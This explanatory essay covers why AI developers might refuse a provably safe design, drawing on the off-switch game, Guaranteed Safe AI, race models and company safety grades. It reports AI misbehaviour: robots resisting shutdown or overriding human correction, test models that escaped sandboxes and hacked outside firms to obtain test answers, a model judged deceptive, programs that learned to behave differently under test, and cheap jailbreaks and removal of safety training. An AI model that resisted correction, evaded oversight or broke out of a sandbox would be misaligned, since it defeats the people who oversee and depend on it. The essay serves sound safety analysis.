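# Why some developers would build unsafe AI even if a provably safe design existed, and how they might be stopped

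## What a proof of safety promises and what it leaves open

Provably beneficial AI is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's term for artificial intelligence that is mathematically guaranteed, under stated assumptions, to make people better off. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, proposed it in *Human Compatible* (2019) as an answer to the control problem, the question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than they are. Alan Turing raised the same worry in 1951, when he told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

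Suppose researchers solve the control problem and prove that a certain way of building powerful AI, the safe design, is beneficial. A developer who finds it slow or confining can still build something else, and if the result is powerful enough, the harm reaches people who had no part in the choice. Russell (2022) called this the issue of adoption in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Solving the adoption problem means getting agreement on a safe design and ensuring that only systems built to it go into use. Anyone who builds or runs a powerful system that doesn't follow the safe design, for whatever reason, is a holdout. How much a holdout matters depends on what the proof guarantees, which is less than the word "provably" suggests.

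### The standard model

Most AI follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine does whatever best achieves it. A route planner gets a cost function and finds the path that minimises it. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward signal and learns, by trial and error, the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Control theory, operations research and much of economics follow the same pattern.

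Developers can state the objective completely for chess, but they almost never can for tasks in the wider world. A capable machine will pursue the objective as written, even where it leaves out something they care about. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of the algorithms that choose posts for social media feeds, which are typically designed to maximise clicks. Such an algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell expects an algorithm that maximises clicks over the long run to learn to do both.

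A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no survival instinct. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has turned it off, so disabling its off switch helps it achieve that goal. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, which are useful for nearly any goal.

### Three principles and the assistance game

Russell's alternative rests on three principles, which are guidance for developers, not lines of code. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which cover everything people care about. It starts out unsure what those preferences are. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour, including commands, requests, choices and failures to act.

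The safety argument depends mostly on the principle of uncertainty, which makes a difference only when the machine can learn more about what people want. If no more information is coming, the machine can average over the possibilities. For example, it can value a treatment at 6 if the treatment is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8 to the patient. Averaging turns the uncertain objective into a fixed one, as in the standard model. But a machine that can still learn more has a reason to ask, watch and wait, and it would lose that reason if it averaged too early.

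Russell and colleagues made this precise in the assistance game, which they first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows how it is determined. The robot begins with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises those probabilities as the human acts. Since the human knows that the robot is learning, the human may choose actions that teach it, and the robot can interpret them as lessons.

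Under certain assumptions about the robot's starting beliefs, the human is no worse off with the robot than without it. This is the most basic sense of "provably beneficial". The robot also tends to avoid changing any feature of the world whose value it does not know.

The assumptions are hard to meet. To infer what people want from what they do, the robot needs an accurate model of how people make mistakes. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality would see a chess player blunder into a lost position and conclude that the player wanted to lose. People also disagree with each other. Their preferences change with experience, so it might be easier for a machine to change what someone wants than to provide it. Russell lists all of these as open research problems.

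### The off-switch game in numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains the result most directly relevant to control. In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action is good.

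Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

A human who always judges rightly will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The 4 that the robot gains by leaving its off switch alone is the harm the human prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a human who never errs, a robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains whenever it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The proof does not depend on the shape of the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise restates the game for a general probability distribution over the action's worth, and the gamble above is a very simple case.

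Humans do err. Let the human make the wrong call with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is now worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 10 × q = 6 − 10q.

This equals 2, the value of acting at once, when q = 0.4. Above that error rate, a robot that cares only about the human's good does better by ignoring the human.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts on its best guess. Whenever the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot does better by deferring as long as the human errs less often than it would. If the robot's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.95, acting at once is worth 9, deferring is worth 9.5 − 10q, and the threshold drops to 0.05. A supervisor who is right nine times in ten is worth consulting at the lower confidence, but at the higher one the robot does better by acting alone. The incentive to accept correction can therefore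 weaken as a machine learns, even if the human gets no worse.

A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who slips often when little is at stake and rarely when much is, and a robot whose belief about the action's worth U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from deferring is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The term on the right is the loss overrides would cause if they happened at random. The term on the left offsets that loss, and it is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track what is good. The paper's example of the loss outweighing the benefit is a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool.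 The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

Another limit is that the robot in the game can learn whether the action is good only from the human's decision. If it could find out some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. A designer cannot fix this by making the robot doubt everything. In the paper's calculations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot less valuable to its owner, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose between. Some developers might therefore reject a safe design that works, because a machine that accepts correction may also be less useful.

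The theorem concerns a robot whose payoff is the human's payoff. It does not apply to a machine that someone has built to maximise clicks, profit or territory, however many deferential machines already exist.

### The other route: Guaranteed Safe AI

The assistance game bases its guarantee on the machine's aims, while a second approach relies on checking what the machine does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Russell co-authored, describes a family of such designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including the uncertainty. A safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Either result depends on the world model being right.

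One example is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory synthesises them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification sets a ceiling on the risk that someone could use a sequence to make a pathogen or a toxin. The system verifies whether each sequence's risk stays below the ceiling and rejects the sequence if it doesn't. The guarantee in such designs can hold even if nobody understands the AI's inner workings. If the guarantee is a formal proof, a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it.

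Advocates of provable safety argue that testing cannot give the same assurance as a proof. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Testers can miss a fault, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during one. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a sound proof short enough for a person to read. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom, and only levels 8 and above count as strong guarantees.

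A proof of safety is only as reliable as its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that confidence is about 90% after a hundred steps and about 37% after a thousand. This is one reason the proposal also includes monitors that watch for errors in the model, backup controllers, and permission to operate for a limited time only.

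The two routes can be combined, because a specification could require that a machine be provably beneficial in the assistance-game sense. But neither ensures that developers will use a safe design. Dalrymple and colleagues note that technical solutions are not sufficient unless people implement them globally, then return to the technical questions.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No frontier system, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability, has a guarantee of either kind. Developers instead test these systems and act on the results. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive. The tests caught the problem in that case, but a model that passes may still be unsafe in ways nobody thought to test. According to the article's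 headline, Russell's view was that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible.

The public programme closest to Guaranteed Safe AI has moved away from frontier models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, under Dalrymple, to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical settings behind a mathematical "gatekeeper" and to build a consensus that it should be deployed only that way. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would drop its machine-learning strand, because frontier models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a new plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes tools for formal verification, which is computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated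 property. The tools would be applied first to cybersecurity and later to things like power grids and medical devices. Such proofs are getting easier to produce as AI learns to write them. But they apply to what AI systems produce, so a proof that a firewall is sound gives no assurance about the model that wrote it. Ammann considers it an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than it looked in 2024.

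Academic researchers are still working on the missing parts. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn world models precise enough for formal analysis. It points to early results on several of the components, but presents the whole as a vision for the next generation of systems.

### Could there be a general guarantee?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) argues that a general proof of safety will never arrive. Even if everyone agreed on exactly how an AI system should behave, Großmann argues, no procedure could certify that a complex system will behave that way across open-ended conditions of use.

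Much of the argument comes from the theory of computation. For a common type of neural network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take impossibly long on the hardest cases as the network grows. For sufficiently expressive programs, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer every time. Monitoring the system while it runs has the same limitation, because deciding whether an action will cause harm is also undecidable when the system is expressive enough. Nor can a finite set of observations generally establish how a system will behave on an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann adds that a system that fails once in a million uses would still fail a hundred times a day, on average, if it were used a hundred million times a day.

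These are worst-case results, as Großmann accepts, and they leave open guarantees for restricted systems. Undecidability means that any universal checker must fail on some programs, but it does not rule out a proof for any particular program, and engineers can choose to write programs that they can prove things about. For example, the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, comes with a formal proof. Ammann cites it as a component that withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

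A frontier model is far more general than a microkernel, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can prove something so general safe. Großmann objects that Guaranteed Safe AI assumes an accurate world model, which is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that with a world model those beliefs are at least explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. That seems right. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, since a machine might predict the world very well by means that no person could read or audit. On present evidence, Großmann has the stronger case for general assistants operating in open environments, and Dalrymple and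 colleagues have the stronger case for systems with a bounded task.

If that is roughly the limit of what can be proved, getting every developer to adopt a safe design becomes harder. A design that people could prove safe would probably be limited to certain tasks, with a verifier checking every output, and a developer who held out would gain by dropping those restrictions.

### Agreement and enforcement

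In *If We Succeed*, Russell supposes that researchers have overcome every technical obstacle, asks whether humanity is then "home free", and answers "not necessarily". *Human Compatible* had already ended with a call for tighter governance of AI, and the later essay divides that task into agreement and enforcement.

Russell is fairly hopeful about reaching agreement. Researchers would first have to settle on the basic ideas and on design templates, so that policy-makers have something concrete to require. Economic interest should then help, because a bad failure would damage the whole industry as well as the firm responsible and its victims, so firms have a reason to want rigorous standards early. Russell sees a small-scale precedent in mobile phone software, where apps already have to meet standards that a machine can check. The precedent is good but limited. It works largely because the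 company that controls the phone can refuse an app, and nobody has comparable control over AI as a whole.

Russell is "less sanguine" about enforcement. The essay imagines a "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world, removes the safety catch, and accidentally destroys the world by deploying a badly designed AI system. Dr. Evil faces the same control problem as any other developer using the standard model. A threat of punishment does little to deter someone who expects to be in charge afterwards, and a warning about the danger only works if Dr. Evil believes it.

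Russell calls the problem of developers building unsafe AI a hugely magnified version of the malware problem, and finds no grounds for optimism in the record on malware. In both cases, the software costs almost nothing to copy, its author may be anonymous or in another country, and defenders have to protect every machine while an attacker needs only one. Decades of criminal law and security products have kept malware at a level most people can live with, but a single uncontrolled AI system could be catastrophic, so the tolerable number may well be zero.

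The comparison with malware is too gloomy in one respect, because anyone with a laptop can write malware, whereas training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Since his 2022 essay, Russell has proposed building safety checks into the chips. The only complete solution in the essay comes from fiction. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune* both describe societies that ban intelligent machines outright, by law and by custom. Russell hopes that institutions that learned to deal with malware might also find a less drastic solution for AI.

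Dr. Evil is easy to confuse with someone who misuses a system that works as designed. An assistance-game robot with only one human to serve will serve that human, who may want to hurt people. How a machine should weigh the preferences of evil individuals against everyone else's is another of Russell's unsolved problems. Großmann cites a game-theoretic result that if an AI cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. This danger would remain even if every developer adopted the safe design. Addressing it requires changing what the design permits or who may use it.

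Enfeeblement could happen without anyone intending harm. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people have handed the running of their civilisation to a machine and can no longer manage without it. Russell thinks that well-designed machines might predict this outcome and withhold some help so that people have to exert themselves. Because exertion is tiring, people might instead build machines that give slightly less weight to humanity's long-term vigour and are slightly more helpful today. Enfeeblement would then become an adoption problem again, because the developers of those machines would have departed from the safe design, even if they meant no harm and had many satisfied customers.

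## Finding out who would refuse the safe design, and why

Russell's Dr. Evil and the maker of a slightly too obliging machine would both refuse a safe design, but a measure that stopped one might not stop the other. A subsidy, for example, might persuade a struggling company but wouldn't persuade a blackmailer. Anyone who wants a safe design used everywhere should therefore start by listing who might refuse it. The list should include each candidate's motive, their resources for building or running a powerful system anyway, any record of similar behaviour, and some idea of what would change their mind.

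### Companies that fear a rival or doubt the danger

Frontier developers need a great deal of money, many specialised chips and engineers who are hard to hire. Their most common reason for refusing a safe design is probably fear that a rival will refuse it first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In a comment published with the grades, Russell, a panel member, accused companies of planning releases even where that would be "demonstrably unsafe".

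Race pressure is, in principle, the easiest motive to address. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they would support slowing down or pausing if other well-funded companies, including those in the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could check. A company that means this would adopt the safe design once a rule bound its rivals too, but until then nobody can tell whether it is sincere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference separately from race pressure because some companies accept a known risk for profit. An indifferent company could make the same conditional offer as one that fears losing the race, then carry on after its rivals had stopped.

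Governments have the same fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, some of the pressure to race comes from a mistaken belief about China, and better intelligence about its plans would reduce that pressure.

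Another developer might think the danger is invented. Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last in the Index, and the panel complained that the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. A proof that one design is safe does not show that others are dangerous, so a sceptic could accept the proof and still see no reason to pay for the safe design.

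Accidents might persuade some sceptics. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the term "warning shots" for misbehaviour that people catch while a system is still weak enough to correct, but thinks it overoptimistic to rely on them. Developers may train away the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause, and a more capable system is better at predicting what its overseers will notice, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Legal liability has the advantage that it can change how sceptics act without having to persuade them.

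### The developer who means to be safe

A company can sincerely adopt a safe design and still run a different one by mistake. Several developers showed in 2026 how this might happen. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and were trying to get the answers to the test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted several experts who thought the models had reached the level of danger at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development.

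The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations. The test environment, run by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to escape from it. Irregular also notified OpenAI of an incident with the same kind of cause. Meta disclosed an incident in August, and Irregular called it the "exact same" issue in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). That month Anthropic also found a fourth incident of its own, from January, which its first review had missed.

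Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is fairly frank about the causes. The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and called the result "a failure of operational security". It also faulted the models, which were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet.

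Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents. By the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in use. This happened even though Anthropic wanted its models to be safe and had people working on this problem.

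Ordinary management works better against carelessness than against the other motives. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests, built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and asked its testing partners to confirm that each environment is sealed before they use it. Outside pressure also helps. Two days after Meta's disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company to question how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. In September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that asks them to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But a company can learn from a failure only if the failure is survivable. A proof also covers only the system that was verified, so even with a safe design, someone would have to check that the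 system in use is the verified one.

### States, believers, criminals and tinkerers

A state or its armed forces may want uses that a safe design would block, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract after refusing. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A developer that sells to an army on conditions may not learn whether the army keeps to them. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system.

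States can fund their own models and exempt themselves from their own laws, so making the safe design cheaper would do little to persuade them to adopt it. They might adopt it if their rivals were held to the same limits. A developer could also offer a version that permits some military uses, but each permitted use would weaken the guarantee.

Some people would not regard replacement by machines as a catastrophe. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988), and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for such a handover rather than resist it. Neither man is known to have sabotaged safety work. The view becomes dangerous if held by someone who decides what a frontier company trains, or who can copy its models. Fines and subsidies would do little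 to sway such a person. It might work better to argue that a machine that maximises clicks would not be the worthy successor they hope for. If that fails, companies can still prevent any employee from releasing a model alone.

Criminals want money or leverage, and very few of them could train a frontier model, so they have to steal one, rent one or trick one. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That was misuse of a commercial system. A criminal becomes a holdout only by running a system that lacks the safe design, and the better that design resists misuse, the more reason a criminal has to look for a system without it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. Two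 models' safeguards held, but the other two models' were each broken for under $300, so the search might be easy. Prosecution will deter some criminals, but strengthening the safeguards of the weakest model would probably do more to stop them.

The holdouts who need the fewest resources are users who alter open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer has published. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. People do this out of curiosity or because refusals annoy them, and most of them probably do no harm. They can work at home and anonymously, so the decision that matters is whether the developer publishes the model.

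### Would anybody buy it?

There is good reason to doubt that developers would refuse a safe design on a large scale. Carlsmith points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, the result would be empty airports, not constant crashes. Similarly, a company whose cleaning robots sometimes killed the cat would struggle to sell them. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The people in charge would also be risking their own lives, just as everyone involved in making a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to keep it contained. The objection is stronger if a safe design exists, because customers can then choose a safe product instead of going without.

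Carlsmith accepts much of this, including that developers are unlikely to release a system that visibly fails to do what they want. He worries about a system that does excellent work and passes its tests, but would seek power in a situation the tests never produced. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people, which will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping anyone, and would take power if that got them more food. Even if this were widely known, somebody facing a pandemic or a close senate race would use them, and candidates who refused would tend to lose.

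Boeing's case arguably supports Carlsmith more than it supports the objection. Regulators certified the 737 MAX, airlines bought it and passengers boarded it. The penalties came after two crashes had killed everyone on board. Aviation became safe by learning from accidents like these, and that method fails if the first accident is too severe to recover from.

Passing a test also proves little if something has shaped the system to pass it. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who was breeding self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. Ofria then varied the test so that they couldn't recognise it, and they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so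 some of them passed. Selection alone produced this behaviour in very simple programs. A machine that understood why people were testing it could do the same deliberately.

The comparison with planes also assumes that the buyer bears the risk. Suppose a release is worth $10 billion to a company and has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company can't lose more than it has. If it is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $500 million, so the release looks very profitable. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where emitters don't bear most of the damage they do, but notes that an AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it. That should make them more careful than an oil company. But a single release may add very little to the total danger, and people have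 often risked their lives for victory, glory or a discovery.

The objection's strength depends on the institutions around the industry. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, yet Carlsmith notes that they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market forces. So the objection holds for products whose faults show early and whose makers bear the losses, but it is weak for an AI system that looks fine until it fails and then mostly harms people other than its developer. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain of events, ending in permanent loss of human control by 2070, at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later.

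### Why the least careful developer matters most

Buyers and sellers also disagree about how dangerous a system is, and the disagreement matters more as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are twenty, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% in one year, and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% in ten.

Now let nineteen of them cut their risk to 0.1%, while the last one stays at 10%. The total for one year is

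1 − 0.999¹⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 11.7%.

Nearly all of that risk comes from one developer. If the other nineteen eliminated their risk entirely, the total would fall only to 10%. If the outlier came down to 0.1% like everyone else, the total would fall to 2%. These probabilities are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but it is a fairly robust conclusion that once most developers are careful, a campaign with limited time and money should direct further effort at the one who isn't.

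Carlsmith argues that developers who spend less on safety may be able to improve their models faster. That would push other developers to spend less on safety too, or leave the least responsible developers with the most powerful systems. This is not inevitable, because responsible companies may have more money and attract better staff.

Developers' risks are not really independent, however. They use similar methods, so if those methods have a flaw, many of them have it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a technique all twenty rely on is unsound, in which case each has a 20% chance of catastrophe per year, and that otherwise there is no danger. Each developer's risk in the first year is still 1%, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now

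0.05 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 4.9% in the first year,

and it stays just under 5% over ten years, compared with 87% before, because there is no danger at all unless the technique is unsound. Correlation makes it less likely that anything goes wrong. It also means that failures come together: if the technique is unsound, about four of the twenty developers fail in the first year, and a society that could contain one failure might not contain four. The mistake at Irregular was a small example, since one contractor's error exposed three of the world's leading developers. Universal adoption of a safe design would itself increase correlation, because a false assumption in the proof would affect every system built on it.

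Correlation between developers' risks lowers the total risk only slightly when one developer is far more dangerous than the rest. The total can't be lower than that developer's own risk, so in the example with the outlier it stays between 10% and 11.9% however the risks are related.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer who refuses the safe design may be well-meaning and careful but too optimistic about the alternative. In "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain step without the others' consent, and each estimates its value with some error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Carlsmith mentions a similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who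 most overrates the prize wins it and pays too much.

The effect grows quickly with the number of developers. Suppose that releasing a system without the safe design would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that developers' errors in estimating this value are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will mistakenly think the release is good 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 58% with five developers and 97% with twenty. If all twenty averaged their estimates, the average would be positive only about four times in a million. Together they have enough information to get the answer right, but they don't use it when each acts separately.

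One remedy is for each developer to set a higher threshold for release. In this example, if all twenty held back unless their own estimate exceeded about 1.4, the chance of a harmful release would return to 16%. They would lose little, because if the release were truly worth +1, at least one of the twenty would still almost certainly estimate it above 1.4. Another remedy is to defer to the group, by pooling evidence, taking a vote or leaving the decision to a body that all of them accept. Both remedies require developers to know that others have considered the same step and declined, which companies tend to keep private. The calculation also assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all twenty have read the same misleading test result, their combined judgment is little better than one developer's.

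The same reasoning can count against caution. If every developer had a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, and useful systems would go unused. A rule requiring the safe design is closer to a group decision than to a veto, as long as the rule-makers also hear from the optimists.

### Counting developers and grading them

If most of the risk comes from the worst developer, somebody has to find out who the developers are. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects that were trying to build AGI. A follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found many projects that the earlier survey had missed. The figure usually given for 2020 is 72 projects in 37 countries.

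Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the investment that followed it, but anyone who repeated them would face the same difficulties. They relied on published information, so their totals are lower bounds. Most of the corporate projects did not state profit as a goal, though many presumably sought it, so mission statements are an unreliable guide to motives. When a later survey finds a project that was already running at the time of the earlier one but was missed, that suggests the counting method is failing.

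More recent counts cover only the leading companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks for managing catastrophic risk that twelve companies had published, using 65 criteria. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on their practices as well as their written policies.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
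|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged the results. The column for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI, is the most relevant to whether a company would adopt a safe design, and no company scores above a D+ in it. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and European, so a law in one region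 would leave at least two of them unaffected.

The grades are an imperfect guide to holdouts. The institute could not verify what companies told it, and it admits that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Four of the nine companies, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer its questionnaire. The panel includes Russell, who has his own safe design to promote. The evaluation by Stelling and colleagues provides little independent check on the grades, because the Index borrowed indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the organisation behind that evaluation.

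A low grade also doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies, so its F may matter less for now than a C at a company with a stronger model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the three companies that disclosed test incidents in the summer of 2026, rank first, second and fourth. Their models may be better at breaking into systems, or the companies may have looked harder and reported what they found. The companies at the bottom of the table have disclosed no such incidents, but that isn't evidence that they have been more careful until they review their test records and publish the results.

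## Measuring how hard competition pushes developers to skip safety

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on how they behave now, but a company with good grades might still drop a safe design if a rival were about to overtake it. This temptation arises in a race, where the first developer to finish gains a large reward and safety work slows developers down. Nobody can measure the temptation directly yet, because no frontier developer has had a provably safe design to turn down. The available evidence comes from mathematical models of races and an experiment in which people raced for small sums of money.

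### How much safety the leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

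A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − D, so that is the most overtaking can be worth. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up gets 1 − e if it does. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

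(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, capped at 1. With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, and the risk is 60%. The leader always wins in this version of the model. It would much rather be careful, but it takes the risk because more caution would let the runner-up overtake it.

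### More rivals and more information

If n teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and µ, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). Each extra team tends to shrink this gap, so the leader can't take as many safety precautions without being overtaken.

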